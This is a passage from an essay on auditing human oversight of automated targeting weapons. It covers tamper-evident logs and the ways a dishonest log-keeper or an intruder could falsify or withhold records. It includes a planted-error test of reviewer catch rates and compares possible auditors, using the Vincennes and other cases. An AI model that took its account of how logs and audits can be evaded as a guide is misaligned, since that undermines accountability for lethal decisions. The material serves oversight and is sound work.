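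In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest. Auditors repeatedly challenge the log-keeper to prove that particular entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, a tree-based design recorded more than 1,750 events a second, which is ample for human decisions about targets. A unit can store bulky video elsewhere and log only its hash.

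A dishonest log-keeper could still give one version to an inspector and another to a parliamentary committee, so the custodians need to compare their top hashes. They can do this easily even without security clearances, since the top hash reveals nothing about an attack. Some custodians must also hold full copies so that missing records can be recovered, because a hash can only be used to prove that a record is gone.

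It is also not enough for a unit to prove that a few records it selected are genuine. If it discloses ten proper strikes, an auditor can verify all ten without learning anything about an eleventh that it withheld. Google's documentation for logs of this kind distinguishes these quick proofs from a full audit, which requires the entire dataset and is expected to be done by only a few dedicated auditors. An auditor without the resources for a full audit should at least choose which records to check.

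### What an intact log can miss

A hash cannot reveal an event that the crew never recorded. Serial numbers can reveal a missing entry, such as when entry 42 follows entry 40, but only if the system numbered the missing event. Counting weapons is a cruder check but often a better one. If a battery started the day with 16 missiles and finished with 13, but its log contains only two launches, somebody has to account for the third missile.

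A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. For example, an officer can type "visually confirmed" without having looked. The same applies to false entries written after an intruder takes over the logging software. Crosby and Wallach promise to detect tampering only if the event was recorded before the takeover, and nobody may know when that happened.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes adding a secure chip to confirm which software was running when a log was written. The paper compares an ordinary log to a logbook that the crew writes. The chip would be closer to an aircraft's flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The log would still record who authorised what. The chip would help expose secretly altered logging software, but it can't establish whether the officer looked at the target, and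 everyone would have to trust the chip's maker.

Munitions are harder to audit because they often destroy their own recorders. The one in the valley lost its link at minute 12, so the ground station has the order, the software version and the data up to that minute, but no record of the attack at minute 17. The munition could try to send a last image by another route before it dives, but an enemy who jammed the first link may jam that too. Without that image, the investigator depends on other aircraft, satellites and the crater. A commander who lets the authority to attack continue after the link fails should know beforehand that he may never find out what the munition detected. This is another reason to be cautious near a town.

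A complete record of approvals does not show what the weapon did afterwards. In the three-entry log, the captain refused at 14:06 but the unit fired at 14:08, and an auditor who looked only at his decisions would conclude that the check had worked. She must also verify that any attack an officer refused or stopped stayed stopped, and that any attack he approved hit the approved target within the permitted time. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that auditors of AI agents in ordinary software must verify both that refused actions did not happen and that approved ones did.

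Evidence of an attack's effect should come from a source other than the crew's report. The crew of the Vincennes recorded that they had destroyed an F-14, and the regional naval headquarters repeated this to its superiors. The aircraft was actually an airliner, which the same headquarters noted hours later was overdue in Dubai.

### Six hundred approvals

Suppose that an officer reviews 600 recommendations from a targeting system and approves every one. If 10 per cent of them were wrong, 60 errors got past him. He caught none, but he might have been unlucky, so the auditor wants to know how good he could be and still miss all 60. If he catches each error independently with probability c, the chance of missing them all is

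(1 − c)⁶⁰.

This falls to 5 per cent when c is 0.049. The 95 per cent upper bound on his catch rate is therefore about 5 per cent, and his review was close to worthless.

But the auditor usually doesn't know how many recommendations were wrong, and her conclusion depends heavily on it:

| Share of recommendations that were wrong | Errors among the 600 | Upper bound on his catch rate |
|---|---|---|
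| 10% | 60 | 5% |
| 2% | 12 | 22% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 63% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

The officer in the last row might be an excellent reviewer who had no errors to catch. His 600 approvals could mean that the software is nearly perfect or that he approves everything without reading it, and a count of approvals can't show which.

The auditor can find out by planting cases that she knows are wrong. Say she mixes in 60 and he rejects 45 of them. His catch rate on those cases is 75 per cent, and with a sample of this size his true rate plausibly lies between 63 and 84 per cent. She can then estimate what he missed among real recommendations. If he also rejected 9 real ones, and investigators confirmed that all 9 were wrong, there were probably about

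9 ÷ 0.75 = 12

real errors, of which 3 got through.

Planted errors test an officer's review only if they are about as hard to spot as real ones. Good planted errors imitate known failures, such as the outdated database entry behind the strike on the school at Minab. The auditor also needs to plant sound recommendations, because otherwise an officer could pass the test by rejecting everything.

Fogarty recommended a test of this kind for air defence crews, who get no practice in deciding that an aircraft is harmless if they train only against attackers. According to the Department of Defense, he suggested that some of the approaching drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the right identification codes, close to simulated enemies.

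A planted target must never reach a live weapon, since approving it by mistake could kill people. The safest test uses the real software and consoles with no weapon connected. Reviewers who know they are in an exercise may take more care than usual, so the result probably reflects their best performance rather than their normal one.

### Who could do the audit

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) describes logs as an input to an audit, which also needs a defined scope, authority, independence and a process for correcting what it finds. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, include auditing in a scale for human control over cyber weapons. A weapon gets no marks for auditing if no log of individual actions survives, and full marks if a body outside the unit can review logs that the unit has kept. None of the eleven state operations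 they scored got more than 0.7 out of 1, though they call the scores illustrative and gave the lowest mark wherever public reports lacked information.

"Outside the unit" is an undemanding test, because another office in the same headquarters would pass. The possible auditors differ much more than that:

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit | Immediate and nearly complete | Judges its own work | Nobody new learns any secrets |
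| Inspector general | Broad, with technical help | Outside the unit but inside the executive | Cleared staff can read secret files |
| Legislature | Depends on what the executive hands over | Separate branch, though party loyalty matters | Closed hearings, with some risk of leaks |
| Ally | Its own recordings, and whatever its partner shares | Separate government that may want to avoid a quarrel | Sharing agreements cover some material |
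| Court | What it can order the parties to produce | Strong where judges are secure in their posts | Governments may resist disclosure |
| International body | Witnesses, imagery and voluntary cooperation | Outside the governments it investigates | States seldom trust it with secrets |

The Vincennes inquiry had excellent access but little independence. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, appointed Fogarty from his own staff, and Fogarty delivered his report 25 days after the shootdown. He recommended no action against anyone, but Crist sent the captain's adviser a letter of censure for failing to ensure that what he told the captain was accurate. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary agreed. Crowe was also reviewing an inquiry that, as the Los Angeles Times noted, had contradicted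 his own first public account of the plane's speed, altitude and flight path. Every official who reached the verdict belonged to the chain of command that had sent the ship, although none of this proves that the verdict was wrong.

The Navy itself investigated the Truman strike group, including the Gettysburg case. U.S. Fleet Forces Command described the investigations as independent, but while they may have been independent of the ships, they were not independent of the Navy. The 152-page report on the Gettysburg came out almost a year after the incident, according to Air Force Times.

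Allies can contribute evidence that the investigating country does not control. A British warship, HMS Beaver, gave Fogarty its own recordings of the radio warnings the Vincennes sent. A second British ship and an Italian one reported that they had not heard any. The recordings are good evidence that the warnings went out, but they do not show whether the airliner's pilots heard them. The plane's flight recorder might have helped, but Fogarty did not have it, and probably only Iran could have supplied it.

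International investigators can publish independently of the military they are investigating, but they may lack access to its records. The UN mission published findings on Minab while the Pentagon withheld its own, but it did not have the Pentagon's files.

For a system in regular use, an inspector general is probably the best main auditor, because cleared staff can examine every record and run planted tests. However, the executive can limit this work. In the United States, the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, although Congress must then be notified. A legislative committee that held the top hashes could at least establish later whether anyone had changed the records. Courts and international bodies would still be needed after a suspected crime, because the government itself may be a suspect.

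### The costs of keeping such records

Military officials have good reasons to divide the storage of logs and delay their publication, but these reasons don't justify keeping the records from auditors with clearances. An enemy could learn from a full log what the sensors detect, how the software ranks targets and when crews may fire, and a single database containing all of this would attract spies. The Department of Defense published the Vincennes report with most of the rules of engagement deleted. Readers can therefore check the airliner's altitude but not Fogarty's conclusion that the captain followed the rules, which an independent auditor with a clearance could have checked for them.

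Officers may also write with an investigator in mind, leaving out their doubts or falling back on safe phrases, as hospital staff did when they had to explain emergency access to patients' files. Keeping the record may take up time they need for the target. Software can relieve much of this by automatically capturing screens, times and button presses, so that officers have to write reasons only when they override something.

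Armed forces could also keep learning from mistakes separate from punishing them. Crowe argued something similar when he opposed the letter to the captain's adviser. He wrote that such a letter was supposed to help an officer improve in private, and that publicity had made that impossible. A promise not to punish honest admissions would probably produce better records, but it must have limits. Investigators need the same records to establish command responsibility for a crime, and admitting a crime in a log should not protect an officer from punishment.

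Recording everything also exposes the operators. A commander who can see how often each reviewer refuses a target and how long each decision takes may press slow reviewers to hurry, which would undermine the review that the log is supposed to protect. The auditor should therefore see the figures for each reviewer, and the commander only the totals. The system should also record who opens the files, and delete voice recordings after a fixed period if there has been no attack or complaint. In the published Vincennes report, the Pentagon removed the names of most of the crew whose mistakes the tapes had revealed, but their shipmates would still have known who had shouted that the airliner was descending.
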